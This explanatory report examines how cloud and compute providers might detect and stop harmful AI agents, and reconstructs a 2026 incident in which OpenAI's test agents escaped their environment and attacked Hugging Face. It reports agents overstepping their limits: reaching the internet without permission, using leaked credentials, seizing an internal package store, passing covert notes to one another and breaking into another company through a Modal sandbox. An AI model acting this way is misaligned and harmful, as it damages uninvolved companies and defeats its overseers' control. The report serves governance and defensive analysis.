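# How compute providers could detect and stop harmful AI agents without invading privacy or shutting down legitimate ones

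## What the question asks and who runs an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or calling online services, with little human supervision. Agents often run on computers owned by a compute provider, a company that rents out hardware. The provider may be a large general cloud company, a smaller firm that specialises in the processors AI models need, or a host of the isolated workspaces in which agents run code. It can switch its machines off, but it usually knows little about what its customers do on them, partly because they pay for discretion. Since at least 2023, researchers in AI governance have asked how a provider could find out that an agent it hosts is doing harm without invading its customers' privacy or stopping harmless agents.

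In a hypothetical case, a small software firm rents a virtual machine. At two in the morning, an agent on that machine is working through a list of network addresses that belong to other companies. It checks which services answer at each address and tries a few common passwords wherever it finds a login page. The person who started it went to bed hours ago. The provider has a graph showing that one machine among many thousands is busier than it was yesterday.

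That graph has several possible explanations. The other companies may have hired the firm to test their defences. The agent may have misread its task, or it may be following hostile instructions from a web page it visited. The owner may also have told it to break in. A customer converting holiday videos overnight would produce much the same graph.

### The people and companies behind an agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three main parties. The model developer trains the AI model at the agent's core. The deployer builds and operates the system around the model and offers it to users. The user starts a particular copy of the agent and gives it a goal. The paper lists the compute provider, which operates the chips and other infrastructure, among the "other relevant actors".

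A company can hold more than one of these roles or share a role with another company. In the white paper's example, a customer uses a scheduling assistant that an outside company built on OpenAI's tools. OpenAI is the model developer, OpenAI and the outside company are both deployers, and the customer is the user. In the night case, the software firm is both the deployer and the user because it runs the agent for itself.

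An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. A provider can only stop instances, and it learns little about an instance from knowing which model it runs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, note that instances of the same system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their instructions. The model behind the night-time probing could be booking someone's flights on another machine at the same time. An instance can also start other agents to do parts of its work, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for telling when one had done so.

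Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. In their account, a system is more of an agent the harder its goal, the more complex its surroundings, the better it adapts to surprises and the less it relies on human help. A provider that wanted to list all the agents on its machines would have to decide where on that scale to start counting.

With so many parties involved, several can easily share the blame for one mistake. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have required a human's consent. The compute provider is reasonably absent from this list, because nothing about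 the machine would have revealed the mistake. In the night case, however, any harm travels out through the provider's own network.

### One agent on three companies' machines

Often only part of an agent runs on the virtual machine. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a program that repeatedly sends the model its instructions, reads the reply, has any requested action carried out and sends back the result. Engineers call this program the harness, though Chan and colleagues use the broader term scaffolding. The actions happen in a third place, wherever the agent's tools are.

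OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for programmers, recommends keeping these apart. The harness holds the loop, the calls to the model, the approvals and the audit logs, while a separate sandbox, an isolated workspace with files and a command line, runs the commands that the model asks for. In that layout the night case goes as follows:

1. The harness, on a cloud where the firm keeps its own software, sends the goal and the record so far to the model, which runs on the model developer's machines.
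2. The model returns a request for an action, say a command to contact a certain address.
3. The harness passes the command to the rented virtual machine at a third company, and the command runs there.
4. The output returns to the harness, which adds it to the record and sends it to the model. The loop starts again.

| Part of the agent | Whose machines | What passes through them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model developer's | Instructions, requested commands, the results sent back |
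| Harness | A cloud that hosts the firm's software | The goal, approvals, the record of the whole run |
| Tools | The provider of the virtual machine | Commands as they run, and the traffic to other companies' servers |

Each company sees only part of what the agent does. The model developer handles a request to contact an address, but it has only the harness's report that the command ran and cannot independently check whether the address's owner agreed to the contact. The firm's harness has the fullest record, but the cloud provider hosting it would not ordinarily read it. The provider of the virtual machine carries the probing traffic but may never learn its purpose.

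Layouts of this kind are ordinary commercial products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a version in which it runs the model and the harness, and only the tools run elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can run the tools on their own infrastructure or at hosts such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel, and one customer, Rogo, is building an analyst agent for institutional finance that way. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a small program on the customer's side collects work from a queue, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back. Anthropic therefore receives the tools' inputs and outputs. According to its *Security model*, however, the company does not inspect the customer's sandbox, has "no visibility" into what the customer's program does with session content after delivery, and leaves limits on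 outgoing network traffic to the customer. According to the same document, a compromised tool can reach any outside host if those limits are not in place.

An agent can be split into even smaller pieces. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of a business analyst's agent that uses one company's model, the business's own add-on to adjust that model, tools from independent suppliers, and a second agent that fetches documents.

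When an agent is split up, shutting down its sandbox may not stop it. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) presents it as an advantage that a run can survive the loss of its sandbox, because the software can restore the agent's state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. In the design described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness treats a dead sandbox as a failed tool call, and the model may retry in a new one. These features are meant for recovering from crashes, but they could respond the same way when the sandbox's host shuts it down deliberately. If the provider in the night case ends the virtual machine, the probing from that machine stops, but the agent may carry on from another.

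At the opposite extreme, a customer can download an openly released model and run it, with its harness and tools, on a single rented machine. Chan and colleagues call such deployments decentralised because they bypass the companies that normally serve agents to users. The model's developer is then not involved in running the agent, and the compute provider may be the only outside company that can see any of the activity.

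An agent can be just a few lines of code that send requests to a model over the network, so there would be no program labelled "agent" to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a tool meant to find unapproved agents on company computers, including those that nobody sells or installs as a product. The tool combines several weak clues from inside a Windows machine, such as the running programs and recent network look-ups. An employer can install it on its own laptops, but a cloud provider normally works from outside the customer's machine and cannot see most of those clues.

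### Four things a provider can rent out

What the customer has rented determines how far outside the provider is. With *bare metal*, the customer gets a whole physical computer. The provider supplies the building, power and network connection, and runs little or no software of its own between the customer and the hardware.

A *virtual machine* is software that behaves like a complete computer, so one physical machine can run many of them for different customers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards agency's reference text, classifies renting one as "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. The agent in the night case runs in the part the customer controls.

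The *code sandbox* is a smaller and usually shorter-lived workspace that software creates for one job and then discards. In Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, each agent session gets its own fresh Linux container, a walled-off set of programs and files. Vercel gives each session its own miniature virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* gives a standard lifetime of seven days, while other sandboxes may be gone within minutes. If the night's probing had come from a short-lived sandbox, there might be no machine left to examine by the time anyone complained.

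With a *managed model service*, the customer sends text to a model that the provider runs and gets text back, without renting a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* distinguishes direct access to the model, where customers write their own harness, from a service in which Anthropic also supplies the harness. In both cases, the prompts and replies pass through the provider's systems, whereas a company that rents out bare metal can provide its service without handling prompts. The term "compute provider" therefore covers companies in such different positions that a duty that is easy for one may be impossible for another.

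### The open questions of 2023

Shavit and colleagues discuss the provider's role in section 4.7 of their white paper, which covers how to interrupt an agent. They suggest that if a user cannot or will not stop an agent that is causing harm, both the deployer and the owner of the hardware might need the power to stop it. They accept that these companies may therefore have to "maintain awareness of roughly what agentic AI jobs they are running", with great care for privacy. The section ends with a list of unanswered questions, two of which define the problem for this report. The first covers two separate issues, so the problem has three parts.

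- What should deployers or compute providers keep track of, in order to determine that a system they host "has caused significant harm, and needs to be turned off"?
- How can they keep that information to a minimum, given users' strong need for privacy?
- What should restrict such shutdowns, so that nobody abuses them "to police harmless or low-stakes usage of agents"?

The first part of the question joins two separate findings with "and". A provider might prove that an agent did damage yesterday and still have no reason to turn it off today, if the owner has already fixed the fault. The phrase "has caused" also refers to past damage, but at two in the morning the provider in the hypothetical case may have seen only an attempt. Whether it may act on an attempt is itself disputed.

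The three parts also conflict with each other. A provider that collects less information intrudes less on privacy, but it is more likely to mistake an authorized security test for an attack. Strict rules on shutdowns protect harmless customers, but a provider needs evidence to meet them, so it has to collect more information.

OpenAI announced grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents and their safety alongside Shavit and colleagues' paper, but its page for the paper now lists the programme as closed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still describes privacy-preserving monitoring by clouds as potentially useful, with major hurdles. It questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, and whether misuse would use enough computing to stand out. The night case is unlikely to stand out if the model runs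 elsewhere, because the heavy computing happens there and the rented machine only has to send small messages to strangers' servers.

### Visibility, monitoring, logging and explainability

The provider lacks what is usually called visibility, which Chan and colleagues define as "information about where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. In the invented case, the provider would need to know that this virtual machine hosts part of an agent, that the software firm operates it, that it works by sending commands to other companies' servers, and whether it does so as part of a security test. The provider already knows where its machine is and whose account pays for it. The hard part is learning why the agent sends those commands, which is also what separates the innocent explanations from the guilty ones.

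Chan and colleagues define monitoring as examining activity as it happens to flag or block a problem. Logging means keeping records for later. They propose both as ways to gain visibility, along with agent identifiers, which are labels that link an agent's actions to an accountable party. People often run monitoring and logging together, but either can exist without the other. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with a messaging app whose filter immediately deletes an abusive message and keeps no copy of the conversation. They also noted in 2024 that some cloud providers offered certain business customers a language model service without logs, as long as automatic abuse checks stayed on.

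Monitors and stored records suit different harms. A monitor has to classify activity as it happens, so it works best with clear rules, such as a limit on the number of unfamiliar servers contacted per minute. It could catch the probing at two o'clock. But if a victim discovers at nine that someone guessed a password overnight, the provider needs a record of which machine contacted which address, and a monitor that stored nothing can't supply one.

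Explainability is whether anyone can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. It would matter to the model developer, who might want to know why the model tried passwords when nobody had asked it to, but it would help the provider less. Although many agents write out their reasoning in plain language, Shavit and colleagues caution that models do not always rely on it. Even a faithful account of the model's reasoning could not establish whether the targeted companies had agreed to the test, because that depends on a contract between people.

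## Whether the compute provider should be able to stop an agent

A company that owns the machines can already switch them off. The dispute is over whether it should get ready to do so against one particular agent, which means keeping staff on call, reserving the right in its contracts and collecting enough information to act in time. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Some agents go on causing harm while their user or deployer cannot or will not stop them.
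2. The compute provider can stop them.
3. The provider can learn enough to know when to do so.
4. The harm that the provider averts is greater than the harm that its mistakes cause.

All four conditions have to hold for the same agent at the same time, which is less likely than it sounds. For instance, the agents easiest for a provider to notice use thousands of chips, and their owners probably have staff who answer the phone at night.

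### What researchers have asked providers to do

Shavit and colleagues would give the hardware's owner an off switch as a backup, because harm could continue while the user was asleep if nobody else could turn the agent off. They also suggest that a deployer or provider could bear some of the responsibility for significant, ongoing harm that it could have halted, which would give it a reason to prepare. Some shutdowns might be automatic. Just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, a provider could halt new work when, for example, many jobs suddenly arrive from unknown accounts. Shavit and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent's identifier could name the data centre and chip it runs on, so that people know whom to call, if users had some way to verify that information.

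*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have cloud providers detect harmful deployments of AI models, work out who is behind them when that is unclear, and enforce shutdowns. Its reason is that most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on big clusters owned by cloud companies, because large models need a lot of memory and renting is usually the cheapest way to get it.

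Some of the tools they list would take a provider little effort. It bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows how much computing each customer uses, and it could check the identity of a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. They also want a "phone line" that law enforcement can use to alert providers. Other tools are harder to build. Providers could ask customers to register the models they run on a large scale, but checking the answers may be difficult, and tracing an incident back to a customer may need more intrusive methods. As a precedent, they cite anonymous websites that sell illegal drugs. The authorities may not find the owner of such a site, but they can get the host to shut down the server.

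Chan and colleagues propose a milder approach, in which a provider that notices a very large deployment of agents could ask the customer for proof of certain visibility measures, such as identifiers or logs. They single out large deployments because many agents multiply what one user can do, and because such deployments use enough hardware to be noticeable. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts a provider's possible duties into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Stopping an agent falls under enforcement, but a provider would need records or verified facts to judge when to do it.

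These proposals are less independent than they look. Lennart Heim, who led the work on the four roles, is also one of Chan's co-authors, and O'Brien and colleagues state that their pages on providers draw heavily on his unpublished work. Most of this writing also concerns large models on large clusters, which pose a different problem from a single rented machine guessing passwords.

### Whether anyone else would stop the agent

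An agent's owner may be unable or unwilling to stop it. In the night case, the owner is asleep. A criminal would want the agent to continue. Chan and colleagues add that a company might keep a faulty agent running because other systems depend on it or because competitors would gain from a pause. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion days before OpenAI noticed its own agents' part in it, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

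However, the provider can resolve many of these cases by phoning the software firm's emergency contact. If someone at the firm stops the agent, the provider has no reason to interfere with the machine. "Cannot stop it" therefore means "cannot stop it soon enough". There is less time to stop an agent than to deal with most software faults, because an agent can take many consequential actions in a row before a person notices.

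**The model developer sees more than the compute provider.** Every action an agent requests passes through the developer that serves the model, so the developer can refuse a request to try passwords and let the agent carry on with everything else. O'Brien and colleagues concede that only developers can restrict single features this way, while a provider may at most share the power to take a whole model out of use. Lawmakers also seem to look to developers first. The Kill Switch Act, a stalled federal bill, would require frontier AI companies to build a way to shut their systems down quickly and let the Department of Homeland Security use it, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

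That is a good reason to call the developer first, but the provider's switch is still useful. If a customer has downloaded an open model or stolen a closed one, the developer can't switch it off, and O'Brien and colleagues see the provider as most useful in these cases. Some developers have also agreed to monitor less. Chan and colleagues report that some business customers can have both the safety filters and the logs turned off. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the escaped agents were the developer's own, so leaving the response to the developer would have meant relying on the company that had failed to contain them.

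**Isolation and narrow permissions should come first.** Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued this in an essay on 23 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* quotes him as saying that no driver relies on the emergency brake as the main protection on the road. Drivers rely on the ordinary brakes and steering, and use the emergency brake as a last resort. Garman wants engineers to build systems whose outcomes stay under control whatever is running inside them. An agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) quotes his comparison of AI models to water, which doesn't intend to enter a basement but will get in through any crack in the foundation.

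The night case shows how strong this objection is. If the firm had limited the machine's outgoing traffic to companies that had agreed to a test, the agent could not have reached anyone else's server, even if it misread its task or followed a hostile instruction. Nobody at the provider would have had to guess the owner's intentions at two in the morning or look at what the customer was doing. The provider needs to know what an agent is for to decide whether to shut it down, but a traffic limit works without that knowledge.

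Garman's company, AWS, sells such controls. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that days after the essay he presented a set of AWS products called "Trust in Depth", one of which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. But people outside AWS take a similar view. The experts Johnson (2026) consulted for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, in the trade publication CyberScoop, think that familiar security practices and policy choices can largely control large language models. Joshua Saxe, who was Meta's technical lead for AI security and now has his own security company, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now* that the industry knew an escape like the one at OpenAI could happen and had not taken the basic measures to prevent it.

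Taken literally, though, Garman's comparison leaves the emergency brake in the car. It supports spending more on prevention than on shutdowns, and it gives no reason to remove the provider's ability to stop an agent. Prevention has gaps of its own:

- The customer usually sets the limits. An owner who told the agent to break in will not set them, and a rule that the agent gets no more permissions than its operator is little help when the operator is the burglar.
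- An agent may get around a limit. Shavit and colleagues imagine one that may not take a certain action but may send email, and so persuades a person to take the action for it. They also doubt that current sandboxes can hold highly capable agents.
- Careful organisations make mistakes. Saxe counts similar incidents within about a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and Britain's AI safety institute. A small software firm is unlikely to do better.

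So owners, developers and containment measures will fail to stop some agents. The number is unknown, but better containment would reduce it.

### Whether switching off a machine stops the agent

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them, so unplugging one server doesn't stop the system. The Indian Express adds that data centres have backup systems meant to save workloads in an outage.

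Suppose the cloud provider hosting the software firm's harness shuts it down. The agent stops, because it runs as a loop between harness, model and tools, and a break at any point halts the loop. The developer still runs the model for other customers, but this is a weaker objection than it may seem, because the model receives no more requests for this agent.

Crash-recovery software can then repair the loop at another host. If the agent has started other agents with their own harnesses, those agents' loops never broke. A provider acting alone can't do much about this. O'Brien and colleagues want developers, providers and regulators to agree in advance on who decides what in an incident and who must inform whom. A split agent is a good example of why this matters, because the host of the sandbox would need to reach the host of the harness before the next restart.

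Other agents never run on a rented machine, or move off it. Chan and colleagues point out that a malicious user could run a downloaded agent on private hardware, or assemble one from several companies' systems, each too minor to attract attention. An agent might also spread by itself across many computers, and no single provider could then stop it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a swarm of rogue agents that persists as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK.

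But these escapes take effort, and many harmful agents, such as one that misread its instructions, have no reason to attempt them. Renting is also the normal way for a business to get computing, and often the cheapest. A provider's switch would therefore probably work well against accidents and careless owners but badly against skilled attackers. It is still worth having, though it offers less protection than talk of emergency brakes suggests.

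In 2026, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that an agent might instead take over the provider. He was writing about "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that specialise in the chips AI models need. In a post on X quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk*, he wrote that these companies have "limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to seize one "to run more copies".

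This is a forecast, and Asianet Newsable reports no case of it. It also reports that two of these companies have described security measures: CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole cloud, and Nebius has brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. But companies that host other people's software and models do get breached. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists several incidents from a few weeks in autumn 2026: a breach at Lightning AI, the loss of users' access keys at Railway, and a breach at Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. It does not attribute these to agents.

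If an agent took over a provider's machines, no one would have a better right to stop it than the provider, since the stolen machines would have no legitimate user to contact and the copies on them no privacy to respect. But the provider might have lost the controls it needed, because staff normally stop workloads through software and the agent could be inside that software. TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware* reports a related worry from Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware. He said in 2025 that much safety work assumes people can pull the plug on the hardware, and he wants kill switches built into the clusters. He did not claim that pulling the plug had become impossible. An intruder who captured such a switch, however, could stop every customer at once.

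### Whether the provider would know when to act

Researchers became interested in providers partly because large amounts of computing are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control AI hardware more easily than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it detectable. The owner of the chips can deny access to them, and anyone with the meter readings can measure their use.

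None of this helps with a small agent like the one in the night case, whose heavy computing happens at the model developer. The firm is an old customer with one machine, so a rule that covers customers with more than 1,000 chips would miss the agent, and so would an alarm for new jobs from unknown accounts. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that need little computing but have dangerous capabilities among the limits of their approach. They also recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from such schemes, as one of several guardrails against harms such as the loss of privacy, and the rented machine would qualify on both counts.

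The objection defeats any plan to find harmful agents by their size, but a provider can still switch off one small machine as easily as a large cluster. It can also find the machine through a complaint. If a victim reports the source address and the time of the login attempts, the provider only has to check one machine against the report, which takes much less monitoring than searching thousands of customers for suspicious behaviour. The phone line in O'Brien and colleagues' list would work this way, as does the takedown of an illegal website.

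A complaint doesn't prove that an attack was unauthorised, though, because the person complaining may work for a company whose security department hired the firm to test its defences without telling the rest of the staff. Some victims also notice an attack only a week later, or never. O'Brien and colleagues add that tracing incidents back to a provider still needs work. So a provider can probably learn enough when the harm leaves traces on someone else's systems and that person reports it quickly.

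### Whether stopping does more good than harm

A shutdown prevents only part of the harm an agent does. It doesn't undo earlier damage. If the agent restarts at another cloud provider, the shutdown prevents only the harm the agent would have done before restarting. If the developer was about to cut the agent off anyway, it prevents only a few minutes' worth. A shutdown prevents the most harm when it comes early and the agent runs on only one machine.

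The harm from a wrong stop varies just as much. A harmless overnight job might lose a few hours. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency, where switching it off could do more damage than the malfunction. Redundancy adds to the risk, since each additional company able to stop an agent could do so by mistake. Chan and colleagues add that a few providers dominate the market, so if they routinely watched their customers closely, they would be watching much of society.

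O'Brien and colleagues leave the concrete consequences of withdrawing a model to future research. Without figures on those consequences, nobody can show that stopping agents does more good than harm overall. This is easier to judge for a single agent, especially if the provider can pause its work without destroying it.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument for letting a provider stop an agent is strongest when a customer runs the entire agent on rented machines, using an openly released or stolen model. The provider may then be the only outsider able to act, and switching off the machines stops everything running on them. The argument is also strong when an intruder takes over the provider's own hardware, as long as the provider has kept a switch that the intruder cannot reach.

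When an agent runs on several companies' systems, the compute provider has good grounds to stop it if the harm is still going on, a victim has reported it with an address and a time, and the customer does not answer. If the developer is monitoring the same agent at the time and can respond, the provider should usually leave the decision to the developer, who can stop the harmful actions without stopping the agent's other work.

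The argument for letting compute providers stop agents is weak when the harm depends on the meaning of what the agent does. Writing a fraudulent letter takes the same computation as writing an honest one, so the provider would have to read its customers' text to tell them apart. The argument is also weak for harm that is over in seconds and for agents in services that people depend on for their safety, and it fails altogether for agents on private hardware.

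At two in the morning, the provider has a weak case for shutting down a software firm's machine if it has only a graph showing that the machine is busy. Shutting down machines on that basis would stop a customer converting holiday videos as readily as a harmful agent. If a hospital calls at 2:20 to report that the machine is trying passwords on its login page, and nobody answers the firm's emergency number, the provider has a good case for cutting the machine's outgoing connections until someone at the firm responds.

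## What each company could see in two recent incidents

The hospital's call at 2:20 helps only if the hospital notices the attack, can identify the machine and reaches somebody who can act. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it took much longer for anyone to do all three. Evidence passed through the systems of at least four companies, and OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect their findings until a week after the intrusion had ended. In another incident, a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba had nearly all the evidence itself but misread it at first.

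In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing how well agents running two of its models could exploit software flaws. It gave them a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the exercises and went looking for them there.

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report behind OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines only the period up to 13 July, so the account of how OpenAI found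 out a week later comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### Warning signs from May to early July

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had given them access to the store only so that they could install software. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging these notes and also saw agents using the internet without permission.

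OpenAI says that on the same day, other OpenAI agents used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's own hosting service. This happened six weeks before Hugging Face became a target, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events are connected.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of OpenAI's research network. The agent in the night case sweeps other companies' servers in roughly the same way. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to post messages to one another. The people on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

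A week later the agents overloaded the store and it went down. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was running the next day. OpenAI reports that on-call staff had seen in June that the agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise this or why it mattered. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were on the public internet again.

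These weeks suggest that visibility alone does not solve the problem. The on-call staff in June already had much of the context, including which test had produced the sweep and that their own company was running it. Knowing the test's purpose may even have misled them, because network scanning is unsurprising in a hacking test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

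### From the first attack to the phone call

Hugging Face later reconstructed what the agents did. Its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July.

For the first two days, most of the activity took place away from Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first ran code in a sandbox at Modal, a cloud company that became their base, at 08:30 on 9 July. That evening they began storing files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, some 44 hours after they had started running code at Modal. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates more than a quarter of the recovered actions to 9 and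 10 July. The companies hosting the agents' tools therefore had traces of the attack on their systems before Hugging Face lost any confidential data.

11 July was a Saturday, and the agents spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over the weekend. The company detected them with software that uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. It disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said it did not know which model was behind them. It had informed law enforcement and changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened at weekends.

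OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. But when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, was about a different test run, in which agents built on another unreleased model were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. At first they saw no connection to the news from Hugging Face.

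The connection emerged on 20 July, almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. In its investigation, it had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI realised through this exchange that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

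Each match alone would have been weak evidence. Several thieves can find the same leaked password, and anyone who found the Organization 1 login could have used that account. A server's name in an attack log may belong to another victim, as it did with Modal's customer. All three matches together are hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were the intruders. But neither company could check for a match without the other's records. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face had given the victim's view, and OpenAI filled in what the victim couldn't.

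### What passed through each company's systems

The table's entries for OpenAI and Hugging Face are based on those companies' own reports. Modal and Organization 1 have not published what they observed, so their entries are mostly inferences from what the agents did there.

| Company | What passed through its systems | What it lacked | When it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, commands and messages, and the alerts of June and July | The knowledge that its agents were the intruders at Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July, connection on 20 July |
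| Hugging Face | Uploads from users' accounts, commands on its servers, use of stolen credentials | The name of the company running the agents | Early in the week of 13 July, by its own account |
| Modal | Outsiders' code in one customer's sandbox, and connections from there to other services | Probably any sign that this code was part of an attack | Not public |
| Organization 1 | Files going into and out of one user's account, with valid credentials | Probably any sign that the user had not sent them | Not public |

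OpenAI (first row) ran both the model and the test environment, so it had far more of the agents' activity on record than a cloud company normally has of a customer's. Even so, Hugging Face, the outside victim, found the intrusion first. It had a strong reason to look for an intruder in its own systems, whereas OpenAI had thousands of test runs in which attacking software was the assigned task.

Organization 1 had perhaps the least evidence that anything was wrong. The agents found a user's login in a public archive of leaked text and uploaded their first file 45 minutes later. From then until 13 July, they used the account to store attack files, credentials and data that other services had returned. To Organization 1, this would have looked like a customer signing in with the right password and uploading files. OpenAI found no evidence that Organization 1 was affected beyond the use of that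 one account.

According to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, an article by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI counted four accounts involved at four outside services. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two.

### Modal and its customer

Hugging Face and OpenAI did not name Modal in their late July accounts. Reuters was the first to report Modal's involvement, according to Fortune (2026). Modal has since said in a short statement that the agents did not compromise its "platform and isolation" in any way. A customer had deployed an application that compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. The agents' code stayed inside that customer's container and, according to Modal, did not affect any other customer's workloads.

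Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, gave reporters the same account. In Claims Journal (2026), he describes a publicly accessible interface that let anyone run code in the customer's sandbox. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), he adds that the agent exploited a vulnerability in the customer's own code.

The account holder was therefore a victim too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who linked the system to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym exercises, and OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents had taken over a CyberGym application. The customer had offered to run strangers' code in a container, but had not agreed to let anyone use it to attack another company. If Modal had looked up who was paying for the sandbox, it would have found what appears to be a genuine research project, and would have been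 wrong to blame that project for the attack.

Modal's defence of its isolation is also incomplete, because isolating customers from one another doesn't stop them from attacking outsiders. As far as anyone has reported, the barrier between customers held, but for five days the agents could still use Modal's hardware to attack a company that wasn't a party to any of these contracts.

Much about Modal's part is not public:

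- Modal's statement leaves open whether the company noticed anything unusual between 9 and 13 July, and whether anybody warned it.
- Modal mentions monitoring controls that it provides to customers, but not what records it keeps itself.
- In late July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, neither OpenAI nor Modal had named the customer or said whether the agents had taken any data. OpenAI has since reported that an agent used the sandbox to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account.

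It would be unfair to infer fault from that silence. The application was built to run strangers' code, so the arrival of such code was no warning. The outgoing connections were better evidence of misuse. Late on 12 July, for instance, the agents connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's private company network, which an application for testing code has little reason to join. But Modal would have needed to recognise the network and know what the application was for to see that the connection was unusual. The customer knew the application's purpose and could have limited the sandbox's outgoing traffic in advance, as Modal now recommends.

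The best record outside OpenAI of what the agents did was on Modal's hardware. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and based its reconstruction on them. The summary that Schneier quotes does not explain how Hugging Face got the logs, or whether Modal or the customer agreed. If Modal had simply deleted the container on 11 July, it might have removed the evidence along with the attackers' base.

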